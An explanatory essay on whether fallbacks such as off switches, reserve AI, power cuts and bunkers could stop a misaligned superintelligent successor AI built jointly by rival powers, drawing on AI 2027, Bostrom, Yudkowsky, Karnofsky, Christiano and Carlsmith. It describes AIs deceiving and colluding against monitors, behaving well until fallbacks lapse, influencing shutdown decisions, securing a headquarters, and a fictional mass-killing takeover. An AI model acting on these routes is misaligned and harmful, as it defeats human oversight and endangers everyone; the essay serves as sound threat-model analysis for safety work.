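# Whether any fallback can work against a superintelligent misaligned successor AI

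## What is a jointly built successor AI, and what would a fallback be?

A jointly built successor AI is a system that rival powers, or the AIs working for them, would design together and hand authority to as part of a settlement between the powers, which it would then carry out and enforce. A fallback is any means the powers prepare in advance to stop, replace, resist or survive the successor AI if it proves misaligned. Nobody has yet built a successor AI of this kind, so every claim about it rests on argument, on scenarios and exercises, or on the behaviour of present AI systems, which are far weaker.

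An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its builders did not intend and would reject. A misaligned AI may still do every job it is given superbly. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including strategy and research. An agent has a decisive strategic advantage when it would succeed if it tried to take over the world. Some people argue that no fallback could work against a misaligned superintelligence with that advantage.

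### Why rivals might build one AI together

The obvious rivals are the United States and China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), they are building the world's most advanced AI, and each views AI as critical to the contest between them, which has led to an accelerating race. Each side has grounds to fear the other's AI even if the other currently means well, because governments change their minds and a state with a superintelligence might be able to overpower a state without one.

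A promise of restraint would help only if the other side believed it. Game theorists call a believable promise a credible commitment, and a device that makes one possible a commitment device. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) separates "soft" devices, such as a penalty for breaking one's word, from "hard" ones that remove the option of breaking it, as when a general burns his boats. Some devices take effect only if several parties consent. A successor AI that enforced a treaty would be a hard device of this kind, because neither government could easily cheat once the AI ran most of the computing infrastructure on both sides. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI against them, notes that an agreement between several countries may allow stronger mechanisms than any one country could adopt alone.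 It adds that present training methods sometimes fail to produce the behaviour developers intend, which is a serious problem for a successor AI.

The idea of settling a rivalry by building a third party is older than the current race. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies in the same position. The companies can trade, and pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, or merge, and pay for the difficulty of getting employees to serve the merged firm. Two AIs could merge without that second cost. They would build a third AI, give it all their information and assets, and have it pursue a weighted average of their goals. If U_A and U_B measure how much each original AI values an outcome, the new AI would maximise the expected value of

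w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B

where w is the weight that the two agree on. Each original AI would have to check the new one only during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. That may well be right for two AIs. It is less comforting if the parties are governments whose experts cannot follow the design.

Arguably, rivals would never need anything so drastic if they agreed not to build superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state builds only because it cannot trust the other to refrain. If so, and if states act rationally, a treaty not to build it would need only modest verification, not heavy enforcement. This argument doesn't cover the later and worse situation a successor AI is meant for, where both sides already have very powerful AIs and neither will give up its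 own while the other keeps one. Governments are a long way from agreeing to either a treaty or a successor AI. Shortly before US–China talks on AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged the two governments to discuss their shared worry about losing control of AI models, but warned against expecting a treaty.

### Consensus-1

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story of one successor AI from its design to its betrayal. *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025, is fiction written as a forecast. Its writers began at the present, kept asking what would happen next, and discarded drafts until they had a version they found plausible. They concede that much of it is guesswork, and they liken predicting the strategy of an AI that outclasses humans to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The story has two endings,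 and they recommend neither. The successor AI, Consensus-1, appears in the one they call the race ending. (A scenario from 2026 also has competing AIs build a Consensus-1.)

Well before any treaty, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a misaligned AI named Agent-4 that does most of its research. Agent-4 designs the next model, Agent-5, around a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and the humans do not notice. During 2028, Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of the American government, while a Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, takes on a similar role in Beijing. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, in a somewhat different way, and the two AIs reach an understanding that harms both countries. Each persuades its own side to arm against the other.

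By 2029 America and China have both built up new weapons, and their superintelligent AIs propose to end the standoff by giving way to a successor, Consensus-1. The two AIs design it together, along with its hardware. The humans believe its goal will be for America, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch as the Americans replace the chips that run Agent-5, and China goes through a similar procedure. The monitors confirm that the replacement takes place, but not what goals Consensus-1 has. Its values are in fact a compromise between those of the two AIs that designed it, and it now has no rival.

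It then behaves well for months. Most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and the public trusts it more with each week that passes without treachery. In mid-2030, when people have begun to get in the way of its factories, it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

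Consensus-1 is misaligned if its builders are the two governments, but not if they are the AIs that designed it, which succeeded completely. This matters because the usual defence of a joint AI assumes that someone has learned how to give a superintelligence the goals they choose. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue in an appendix that a treaty-keeping AI is impossible today but would be easy once that problem is solved, because whoever can align a superintelligence to a company's rulebook can align it to a treaty. In the race ending, Agent-4 has solved the problem.

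According to the same appendix, neither side would need to trust the other during the handover. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it must fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the treaty-keeping AI, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Either side could hide a few datacentres, but once most chips run the new AI, the AI on each country's own machines is required to find them.

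This feature is attractive in a treaty but alarming for anyone who wants a fallback, because a reserve AI (one that people keep outside the successor's control, to use against it or in its place) looks just like a hidden datacentre. The problem is sharper in the other ending of *AI 2027*. The Consensus-1 in that ending has a better-behaved American parent, but its duty to enforce the treaty overrides any later order or attempt at retraining. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns more generally that commitments AI systems make can backfire by "preventing recourse in high-stakes scenarios". *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post by Dai, suggests that an AI which humans can shut down or alter could probably not merge with one that humans cannot. The powers might write an exception into the settlement, such as an off switch that works only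 if both governments turn it. But they would have to want the exception before the handover, and bargain for it with AIs that may not want it.

One commentator on *AI 2027*, Gatlen, doubts that two such AIs would strike the deal. If Agent-5 is much more capable than its Chinese counterpart, the weaker AI cannot tell whether Agent-5 is cheating in the successor's design. An AI's values are also bound up with its whole architecture, and extracting them and blending them with another AI's might take longer than either AI has. Gatlen proposes that the AIs might prefer a lottery. Suppose a fight has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving the Chinese AI in control. A lottery that deletes the Chinese AI 80% of the time and Agent-5 20% of the time keeps the four-to-one odds and removes the risk of mutual destruction. Gatlen admits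 that someone would have to enforce the lottery too, and no one stronger is around to do it. These are reasons to think a successor AI less likely, but they don't help people who already have one. The verification objection makes those people's position look worse, because if a near-superintelligent AI could not check the design, a committee of human inspectors has little hope of doing so.

### Kinds of fallback

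Sorted by what they do, fallbacks come in five kinds. A real plan would probably combine several.

1. Switch the successor AI off. People order its operators or its hardware to halt, and the order takes effect.
2. Return to earlier systems. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain catches Agent-4 lying, shuts it down and restarts Agent-3. It does so before Agent-4 has any hold on the army or the economy.
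3. Oppose it with reserve AI. The reserve might attack the successor, defend people against it, or take over its duties.
4. Deny it power and networks. People cut electricity and communications from outside, by force if necessary, so this does not depend on the AI's own controls.
5. Keep people alive and able to rebuild. Bunkers and submarines belong here, and so would stores of seed, tools and knowledge.

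The question of whether any of these would work is unclear because "work" has at least four meanings. A fallback might deter the AI from attacking because of the risk that it would lose. It might stop an AI that has already turned on people. It might let people recover after the AI has done great harm. Or it might only limit the loss, leaving the AI in charge but the outcome less bad than it would have been. Someone who says that all fallbacks are useless and someone who says that they are well worth having may mean different things by "work".

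In the race ending, the months before Consensus-1 show how an off switch can deter a coup without preventing a takeover. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup, but it does not, because humans could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried. It instead takes over more slowly, giving good advice and trading favours until the people who could use the switch would not consider it. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that Agent-5 loses almost nothing it values by waiting, since a few years' delay gives up only a sliver of the resources it hopes to gain in space. A deterrent of this sort protects people much better from a hasty AI than from a patient one. The case is fictional, so it cannot show how a real AI would behave.

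The bunkers in the same story fail in all four senses. If the drones had missed a few thousand people, the bunkers still would have stopped nothing, but they would have limited the loss. They might also have made recovery possible if the AI had later left the survivors alone.

### What the answer depends on

Whether a fallback works, in any of these senses, depends mostly on three quantities. One is the capability gap, meaning how much more capable the successor AI is than the people and machines that would oppose it. When OpenBrain catches Agent-4, the gap is modest enough that weaker models can still read Agent-4's messages quickly and help the researchers find its lies. In the race ending, most of the monitoring of Agent-5 falls to Agent-2, which is far too weak to do it effectively.

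The detection window is the time between the first detectable sign of misalignment and the point after which no fallback can stop the AI. In the race ending, by November 2027, weaker AIs have flagged some of Agent-4's lies, and the company is ignoring urgent memos from its alignment researchers. In the story, December is the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of control, so the window lasts perhaps a couple of months, and nobody uses it. The two governments don't switch on their joint AI, Consensus-1, until 2029, more than a year after the window closes.

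The remaining quantity is independence, or how far the fallback can work without relying on anything the successor AI designed, runs or influences. OpenBrain's monitoring of Agent-5 has almost none. Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. Two of the models that monitor it are obsolete, and another, Agent-4, is colluding with it. In a subtler case from the slowdown ending, American diplomats who suspect DeepCent-2 offer China a set of tests to run in its own datacentres. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those datacentres, since that role could have let it influence the results.

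These quantities affect one another. A wide capability gap makes signs of misalignment harder to spot, so the window opens later. It also lets the AI act faster, so the window closes sooner. Finally, it reduces independence, because people will be tempted to let the successor AI, as the most capable system available, design the safeguards.

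## Why might every fallback be useless against a far more capable AI?

The case against fallbacks takes only a few steps. Suppose that a successor AI is misaligned and far more capable than the people and machines that might oppose it. Then:

1. It can foresee the fallbacks that people have prepared.
2. It can behave well for as long as any of those fallbacks threatens it.
3. It can therefore choose the moment at which to act.
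4. By that moment it has a decisive strategic advantage.
5. So the fallbacks fail, and they all fail together.

The parts of this argument come from four works on AI in general, published between 2014 and 2025. None is about a treaty-keeping AI.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn". A weak AI cooperates, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning or provocation and begins to remake the world to suit its own goals. Bostrom imagines decades in which smarter driverless cars crash less often and smarter military robots do less collateral damage, so people conclude from the data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment, get excellent results and let it out. The data were accurate for the weak systems but didn't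 show how the strong one would behave.

Good behaviour is poor evidence that a far more capable AI is aligned, because a patient misaligned one would behave the same way. If both kinds would certainly behave well for a year, a year of good behaviour should not change anyone's estimate of which kind they have.

Bostrom warns against defining the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might not care about its own survival if it expects its programmers to replace it with a new design that has similar goals. It might then choose to malfunction in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined the wreck would think they had learned something and would trust the next system more. The off switch would work, but it would not protect them from that next system. A treacherous turn also doesn't require a plot from the start. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for years the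 best way to do this is to be useful and pleasant. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. An inspector who read its intentions a year earlier would have found nothing wrong with them.

Bostrom adds that any attempt to stop an AI will fail if it already has a decisive strategic advantage. This is true, but only by definition. The claim that needs defending is that a misaligned AI would gain that advantage before anyone stopped it.

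### Two routes to a decisive advantage

One possible reason is that the AI would be intelligent enough to foresee every fallback. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, that people cannot check all the possibilities a smarter AI examines, and so cannot foresee all its options. The case against fallbacks instead requires the AI to foresee our options, which seems easier because there are only a few kinds of fallback and people have written about most of them.

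In Yudkowsky's example of a winning move, an AI with an internet connection emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the results in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds tinier machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence to find something better. The AI would attack once it was confident of winning and saw little chance that waiting another month would change its plan. Such an attack would kill people before they could start any fallback that needs them to respond. Whether intelligence could achieve this much is disputed. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the safety problem if they had a century and unlimited retries, but he doesn't expect them to get either.

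Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the same case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and argue that a conflict with a superintelligence would not be close. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the book's website, they write that AI companies saw their models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and found reasons to dismiss each incident. If so, an AI only has to keep its lapses small enough for people to explain away while it waits. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

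Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that even AIs no smarter than people could win if there were enough of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, and assuming that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent hardware to run more copies.

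Karnofsky accepts that if people realised what was happening, they could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need somewhere safe to operate from, which he calls a headquarters. They might get one by recruiting human allies to rent property, or by faking a company's records so that its servers seemed to be doing their normal work. Until then they would mostly behave themselves, because small uprisings would fail.

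This version assumes much less than Yudkowsky's, which makes it easier to believe, but it also makes a weaker case that every fallback would fail. A hundred million human-level planners would anticipate human fallbacks about as well as a very large and diligent general staff would, which is well but not perfectly. They would also have to act together. Karnofsky assumes they would, because he is asking whether such an attack could succeed, not whether it would happen.

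### Why adding fallbacks may not help

A government worried by this might still hope that having several fallbacks would keep it safe. Suppose it has five, each of which works 80% of the time, and they fail independently, so one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, which most people would accept.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is capable enough to defeat every fallback at once, and that the fallbacks fail independently only if it is not. If c is the chance that the AI can defeat them all, q the failure rate of each fallback otherwise, and n the number of fallbacks, then the chance of total failure is

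c + (1 − c)·qⁿ

With c at 50% and q at 20%, the numbers come out as follows.

| Number of fallbacks | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if there is a 50% chance that the AI can defeat them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 4% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 50.02% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 50.00001% or less |

A second fallback is worth having, but fallbacks beyond the third barely reduce the risk. Adding a sixth would cut it by about a hundredth of a percentage point, while reducing c from 50% to 40% would cut it by about ten percentage points.

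The 80% in this example is the success rate when the AI cannot defeat every fallback. If a fallback works 80% of the time overall, the chance that every fallback fails is at most 20%, because that one would have to fail too. So anyone who gives the AI a 50% chance of defeating every fallback cannot consistently believe that any of them has an 80% chance of working overall. People who test each fallback separately, against opponents weaker than the AI, could easily believe both.

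Fallbacks could also fail together because they depend on the same decision. An off switch, a reserve AI and a power cut are all used only after somebody decides that the AI has gone wrong. An AI that could prevent or sufficiently delay that decision would not need to be clever enough to defeat each fallback separately. Bunkers that already have people in them are an exception because they don't depend on that decision.

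Lowering c therefore means finding fallbacks that do not depend on out-thinking the AI. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at the American research organisation RAND, think there may be some. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, they point out that a superintelligence would still face the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They describe two people who want to exchange a message while an ever more capable AI tries to read it. The pair move their keys offline, shield their equipment, change to stronger codes and finally use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and is destroyed after one use. Without the key, the AI can learn nothing from an intercepted message about what it says, however intelligent the AI is.

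An AI could still persuade or deceive the people who hold the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion might fail, that a failed attempt might expose the AI, and that requiring several people to consent makes persuasion harder. They present this as a hypothesis for engineers to test, and claim only that such safeguards might deny, delay or expose an attack. Yudkowsky allows that a superintelligence might not beat a person at something as simple as noughts and crosses, but he expects it to win in a domain as complicated and poorly understood as the human mind. Cutting a cable is a similarly simple task, but the decision to cut it depends on human minds, where he expects the superintelligence to have the advantage.

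### What a settlement would add

Nearly every step of the argument gets stronger if the AI is a joint successor. The reasons below are inferences from how a settlement would have to work.

The AI may be able to read about the fallbacks, in which case it wouldn't need to foresee them. It has to carry out and enforce the settlement, so it must know the terms, and any fallback that both governments agreed to will probably be among them. A misaligned AI could learn whom to mislead, and for how long, from an annex that named the officials who hold the keys to the off switch and specified how quickly they must act. Putting the details in a secret protocol might not help, because the AIs that helped the powers negotiate would probably know about it. A fallback that one government hid from the other would look like cheating.

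The AI may also administer the fallbacks. If the settlement puts it in charge of inspections, electricity and the security of datacentres, it controls much of what people would use against it. The two governments would have given it a headquarters, whereas Karnofsky's AIs have to find their own.

By then the powers may have dismantled their old AIs, as both do in *AI 2027*, so a government that later wanted to switch back could not.

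Another problem is who decides to shut the AI down. *Un-unpluggability*, a post about why people might be unable to switch an AI off, raises the question of who "we" are when we say we could just unplug it, and how we would agree to do so. Here, "we" are two rival governments, each likely to suspect that the other's alarm is a pretext for breaking the settlement. Requiring both to approve a shutdown would prevent either from ending the settlement alone, but the AI would then have to win over only one of them to stay on. Letting either act alone would mean the AI had to win over both, but it would also let either government end the settlement whenever it wanted.

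Having two governments helps in one respect, because two intelligence services that distrust each other and report to different leaders are harder to fool than one. That advantage lasts only while each service has sources of information that the AI does not supply.

### The argument from computability

Some people have tried to prove mathematically that nobody could contain a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

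A perfect safety checker, Harm(R, D), would correctly determine whether running any program R with any input D would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people. T on its own affects nothing outside the computer, so the new program harms people if and only if T stops. The checker's answer for the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. This works for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Therefore, no perfect checker exists.

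Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't rule out stopping a particular AI. The main objection, made by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), is that the theorem is about a procedure that must work for every program, whereas engineers care about the program they are building. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is entirely predictable. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run arbitrary programs, since its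 builders could design it not to, and none of the problems they want it to solve requires that ability.

The paper's argument is also limited by its definition of containment, under which a machine is containable if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Cutting the power to every datacentre at the first sign of trouble might prevent all the harm without any prediction of what the AI would have done, but it would not count as containment, because it would also stop a harmless AI. A fallback can be that crude, because its users want to stop one system and will accept false alarms if they are rare enough.

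The proof also doesn't depend on the AI being clever, and applies equally to ordinary software. In a 2016 draft, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that people use their phones every day without any proof that launching an app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubted that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is about the AI's capability and isn't part of the proof. In the published version, they accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily low, though never zero. So the result rules out a method that could always determine whether a successor AI is safe, but it doesn't rule out a working off switch.

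### When the argument fails

The five steps depend on an unstated assumption that waiting improves the AI's position faster than it raises the risk that someone will discover its misalignment or replace it. An AI can wait for the best moment to act, but even that moment may not be good enough. If the fallbacks held up indefinitely, a patient AI would keep behaving well indefinitely, and its builders might never learn or much care that it was misaligned. The assumption would hold for a successor AI that runs more of the economy each year, but it might not hold for one whose authority lapsed unless both governments renewed it.

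If the AI's total advantage is small, it may never become decisive, and the fallbacks may fail separately rather than together. An AI only slightly better than its opponents will also fail to foresee some things. By Karnofsky's reasoning, though, the total advantage is small only if the AI has little advantage in numbers and resources as well as in intelligence, which is unlikely under a settlement that gives the AI most of the world's computing power.

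The dispute over speed is mostly between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup with little opportunity for resistance, and that people would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm. But he thinks the world is very unlikely to reach that level of AI in one leap. He argues that before any AI could overwhelm humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker AIs would either have greatly advanced human research or have killed people in more boring ways. He also doubts that AIs would hide their abilities while lying in wait, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things, which weeds out systems that hold back.

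This is a strong reply to the idea of an AI that appears without warning, and it weakens the premise that the AI's advantage is decisive before anyone can react. But it applies more to hidden abilities than to hidden goals, because developers may know quite well how capable an AI is and still be wrong about its goals. The gradual progress Christiano expects would also still be fast by ordinary standards. He expects the world to go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable in years, not decades, and sees a real chance that it will take months. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises the possibility that progress will be gradual and predictable until AIs can do research on their own, and will then jump. It is unclear how much a delay would help. One commenter on *The Problem*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,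 judged that three years of work with near-human AI would make a takeover about a third as likely, but this is a personal estimate.

Two parts of Christiano's reply apply poorly to a joint successor. First, he expects governments to respond strongly and effectively to an AI developer that tries to take over the world in secret, but here the governments themselves would have put the AI in charge. Second, the AI's authority may rise suddenly even if its capability rises smoothly. Two powers could spend ten years watching AI improve by small steps and then hand over their infrastructure in a few months. If they transferred power as gradually as they had built the AI, and kept the means to take it back at each stage, they would get more of the benefit Christiano describes.

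Finally, the AI may be unsure whether its advantage is decisive. Yudkowsky's AI waits until it is confident, but a real one might gamble because it expects a rival to overtake it or its builders to retrain it. If it acts on an accurate estimate that it has a 70% chance of winning, it will lose 30% of the time. The premise that it acts only with a decisive advantage would then be false, and the fallbacks could sometimes work. The calculation above put the chance of total failure at about 50%, assuming the AI attacks whether or not it can win. An AI with perfect knowledge and no reason to hurry would attack only in the half of cases where it could win, so the fallbacks would fail against every attack. In the other half, it would not attack.

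## How many chances would there be to correct a mistake?

Arguments against fallbacks often add the premise that humanity will have few chances to correct a misaligned superintelligence, and perhaps only one. Engineers usually make a new machine safe by letting early versions fail and fixing what broke, which they can't do if the first serious failure kills them. Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this premise in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running a dangerously intelligent AI, meaning the first deployment whose failure nobody could correct afterwards. He thinks practically all of the danger comes from having to succeed on that try.

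### Three claims in one phrase

People who use the phrase often mean that failure would be irreversible, that failure is likely, and that people can learn too little from safer trials to prevent it. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

An action isn't necessarily worrying just because a mistake would be irreversible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of taking a sip from a bottle of water he has bought. If the water contains a deadly poison, he won't get to learn from his mistake, so the sip is a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water is safe. He can drink it anyway, because that assumption is almost certainly true. The first bottle isn't special either, since someone who never wants bottled water to upset their stomach needs every later bottle to be safe too.

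The chance of failure depends on how AIs acquire their goals, which nobody understands well. Carlsmith notes that a deployment might be safe for reasons its builders do not know. For example, training might rarely produce AIs that fake good behaviour to gain power later, in which case the builders would not have needed any special skill to avoid disaster. They would still have gambled with everyone's lives, because they didn't know this when they deployed the AI.

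The most disputed claim is the one about safer trials. Carlsmith's example of a complicated project that went right on the first try is the moon landing, which engineers managed by working in lower-stakes settings that were enough like the real one. Yudkowsky thinks this won't work for AI, mostly because of what such settings leave out. Developers can only train an AI at a level where its mistakes don't kill them, so its good behaviour has to carry over to conditions that its training never included. Some problems may also appear late. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. If that problem is about midway in the order in which problems appear, around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. Researchers could try to provoke the late ones early, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in the laboratory,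 and find solutions that still worked outside it.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares the problem to the loss of the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up for eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on the ground could have faithfully reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky adds that NASA understood conditions in space far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI.

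Christiano accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the first critical try has to succeed, but he thinks people can learn something about alignment before it. Yudkowsky replied in 2026 that he had claimed only that they would not learn enough. If so, they disagree about how much people can learn, and neither side has measured it. Carlsmith writes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that researchers can test an AI in a vast number of safe situations, at computer speed and often cheaply, which nobody can do with a human being. But he adds that the more capable the AI is, the fewer situations are safe. Even a long conversation with a superintelligence could be dangerous if it is manipulative enough.

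### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith suggests that the first critical try comes when AIs first gain a decisive strategic advantage. From then on, people are safe only if the AIs choose not to harm them. He distinguishes four types of advantage, including some that a group of AIs can have even if no single AI in it does.

| Type of advantage | What it means | What disaster requires |
|---|---|---|
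| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from any other AI | That AI tries |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together, and could arrange to do so | They all try, and they coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if a group of AIs all sought power within a short period, even separately | They all do so within that period |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | They all do so at some time in that period |

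Carlsmith thinks people can avoid the unilateral type, and should try to, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI. The coordination type is harder to avoid because the obvious way to restrain one superintelligence is to use others, and the whole group could overpower everyone else if its members joined forces. People might prevent this by denying the AIs any private way to communicate.

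That would not remove the danger from short-term correlation, because a war, a natural disaster or the sight of one AI rebelling could give many AIs a reason to seize power at the same moment. Time helps more with long-term correlation. If an AI escapes from its developers in one country and an unrelated AI escapes in another six months later, people have those six months to deal with the first before they face the second.

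A takeover by a joint successor would be unilateral almost by design. Carlsmith counts copies of an AI as one agent if they share a common origin and pursue the same goals in the world, so millions of copies of the successor, running the datacentres of both powers, could count as a single AI. Before the settlement, each power's AI would have had to take the other into account, so a takeover would probably have needed both to cooperate, as Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 do in *AI 2027*.

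Suppose that two rival AIs each have an independent 20% chance of being misaligned. The chance that both are misaligned is then 4%. A single successor with the same 20% chance would be five times as likely to leave the world with only misaligned AI. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because rival developers use similar methods and probably make similar mistakes. The two governments might also take more care over a joint AI than either took over its own. But they would need to take much more care to make up for losing an independent AI that could refuse to join a takeover.

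A settlement would also remove chances to recover from smaller failures. When one of several AIs goes wrong, other countries can keep using theirs while developers elsewhere check for the same flaw. But a flaw in the successor's goals would be present everywhere at once if every major datacentre ran it, so there may not be six months between the first failure and the next.

However, a settlement that prevents a war also removes one of the shocks that might set off many AIs together. Having several AIs also helps only if they do not combine against people. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to negotiate a deal that suits all of them and leaves people out. If he is right, the world before the settlement offered fewer chances to correct a mistake than it seemed to.

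### First try or last try?

In *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Barnes (2024) told philanthropists that developers must give a powerful AI the right goals, and make it adopt them, on the first try. Matthew Barnett objected in a comment that the first general AIs will be too weak to overpower humanity, and that people will probably have many attempts at aligning such systems before any of them can. He wrote that if "first try" just means the last system people build before losing control, "last try" would be a better term.

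Barnett is right that a joint successor would come after a long line of weaker systems, and that its builders would know much more about AI than anyone does today. He also doubts that the dangerous system would be humanity's own try, since AIs would do much of the research behind it. He may be right, but this is hardly reassuring, because if earlier AIs designed the successor, people would have practised supervising AI designers and had less practice at designing such an AI themselves.

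Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that, however many systems come first, people must at some stage rely on a theory of how the AI thinks, and that theory has to be right the first time the AI really can seize power. He imagines a country that is considering making a man called Bob its dictator and tests him first as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job, so the country can't tell from the trial what he would do once he commanded the army. A good theory of Bob's mind might let people predict this, or stage a convincing imitation of real power, but they would be relying on the theory to judge whether the imitation was close enough.

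Soares also uses Newtonian mechanics to show how a theory can pass thousands of tests and then fail. Newton's theory predicted almost everything people could observe, with only small anomalies, such as a slight error in its prediction of Mercury's orbit. But someone who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. It still works well for putting a satellite into orbit, so a theory need only be good enough for the job. The job in a settlement is unusually demanding, because two governments would be appointing a ruler whose record came from a time when they could still dismiss it.

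*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* makes a different objection. Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a bigger reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. The reviewer says that experience with AI so far does not suggest such a ladder, and complains that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but not the reactors and spacecraft that worked. A comment on the review replies that people must still generalise from failures they can learn from to a failure that "kills the observer", even if progress between the two is continuous. This seems correct, because experience with earlier AI can make a safe outcome more likely but cannot include a failure that kills everyone.

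The most hopeful answer to Soares is that behaviour sometimes carries over well to new conditions even when nobody fully understands why. *Giving AIs safe motivations* points out that you can be confident your best friend wouldn't kill you if he had the chance, even if he has never had one. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), also by Carlsmith, adds that image-recognition systems make mistakes no human would, yet can be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. That is evidence against the idea that strange minds always fail in new conditions. But image-recognition systems don't choose when to fail, as an AI planning a treacherous turn would, so they are much better evidence about accidental failures than about deliberate ones.

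### Five successors in a row

After surviving one try, the powers may face another if they want to replace their successor AI with a better one. *Giving AIs safe motivations* counts each further step into dangerous conditions as a separate try. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post imagines a limited number of such rounds, ending in either catastrophe or a handover to AIs that can be relied on from then on.

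Suppose there are five successors in turn, and each has a 20% chance of failing in a way that would be catastrophic if nobody corrected it. With no fallback, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Now add a fallback that recovers from 70% of failures. The chance that a given successor fails and the fallback does not save the situation falls to 0.2 × 0.3, which is 6%. Over five successors the risk is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. In general, if f is the failure rate, r the share of failures that the fallback recovers, and n the number of successors, the risk is

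1 − (1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ

These illustrative numbers assume that the rates stay the same from one successor to the next, that nobody learns anything along the way, and that each failure and each recovery is independent of the others. None of these assumptions is very realistic. Later successors would probably be more capable, so the fallback might recover from fewer failures. On the other hand, Carlsmith notes that a safe first step is evidence that the method works, and that the resulting AI could help with the next step.

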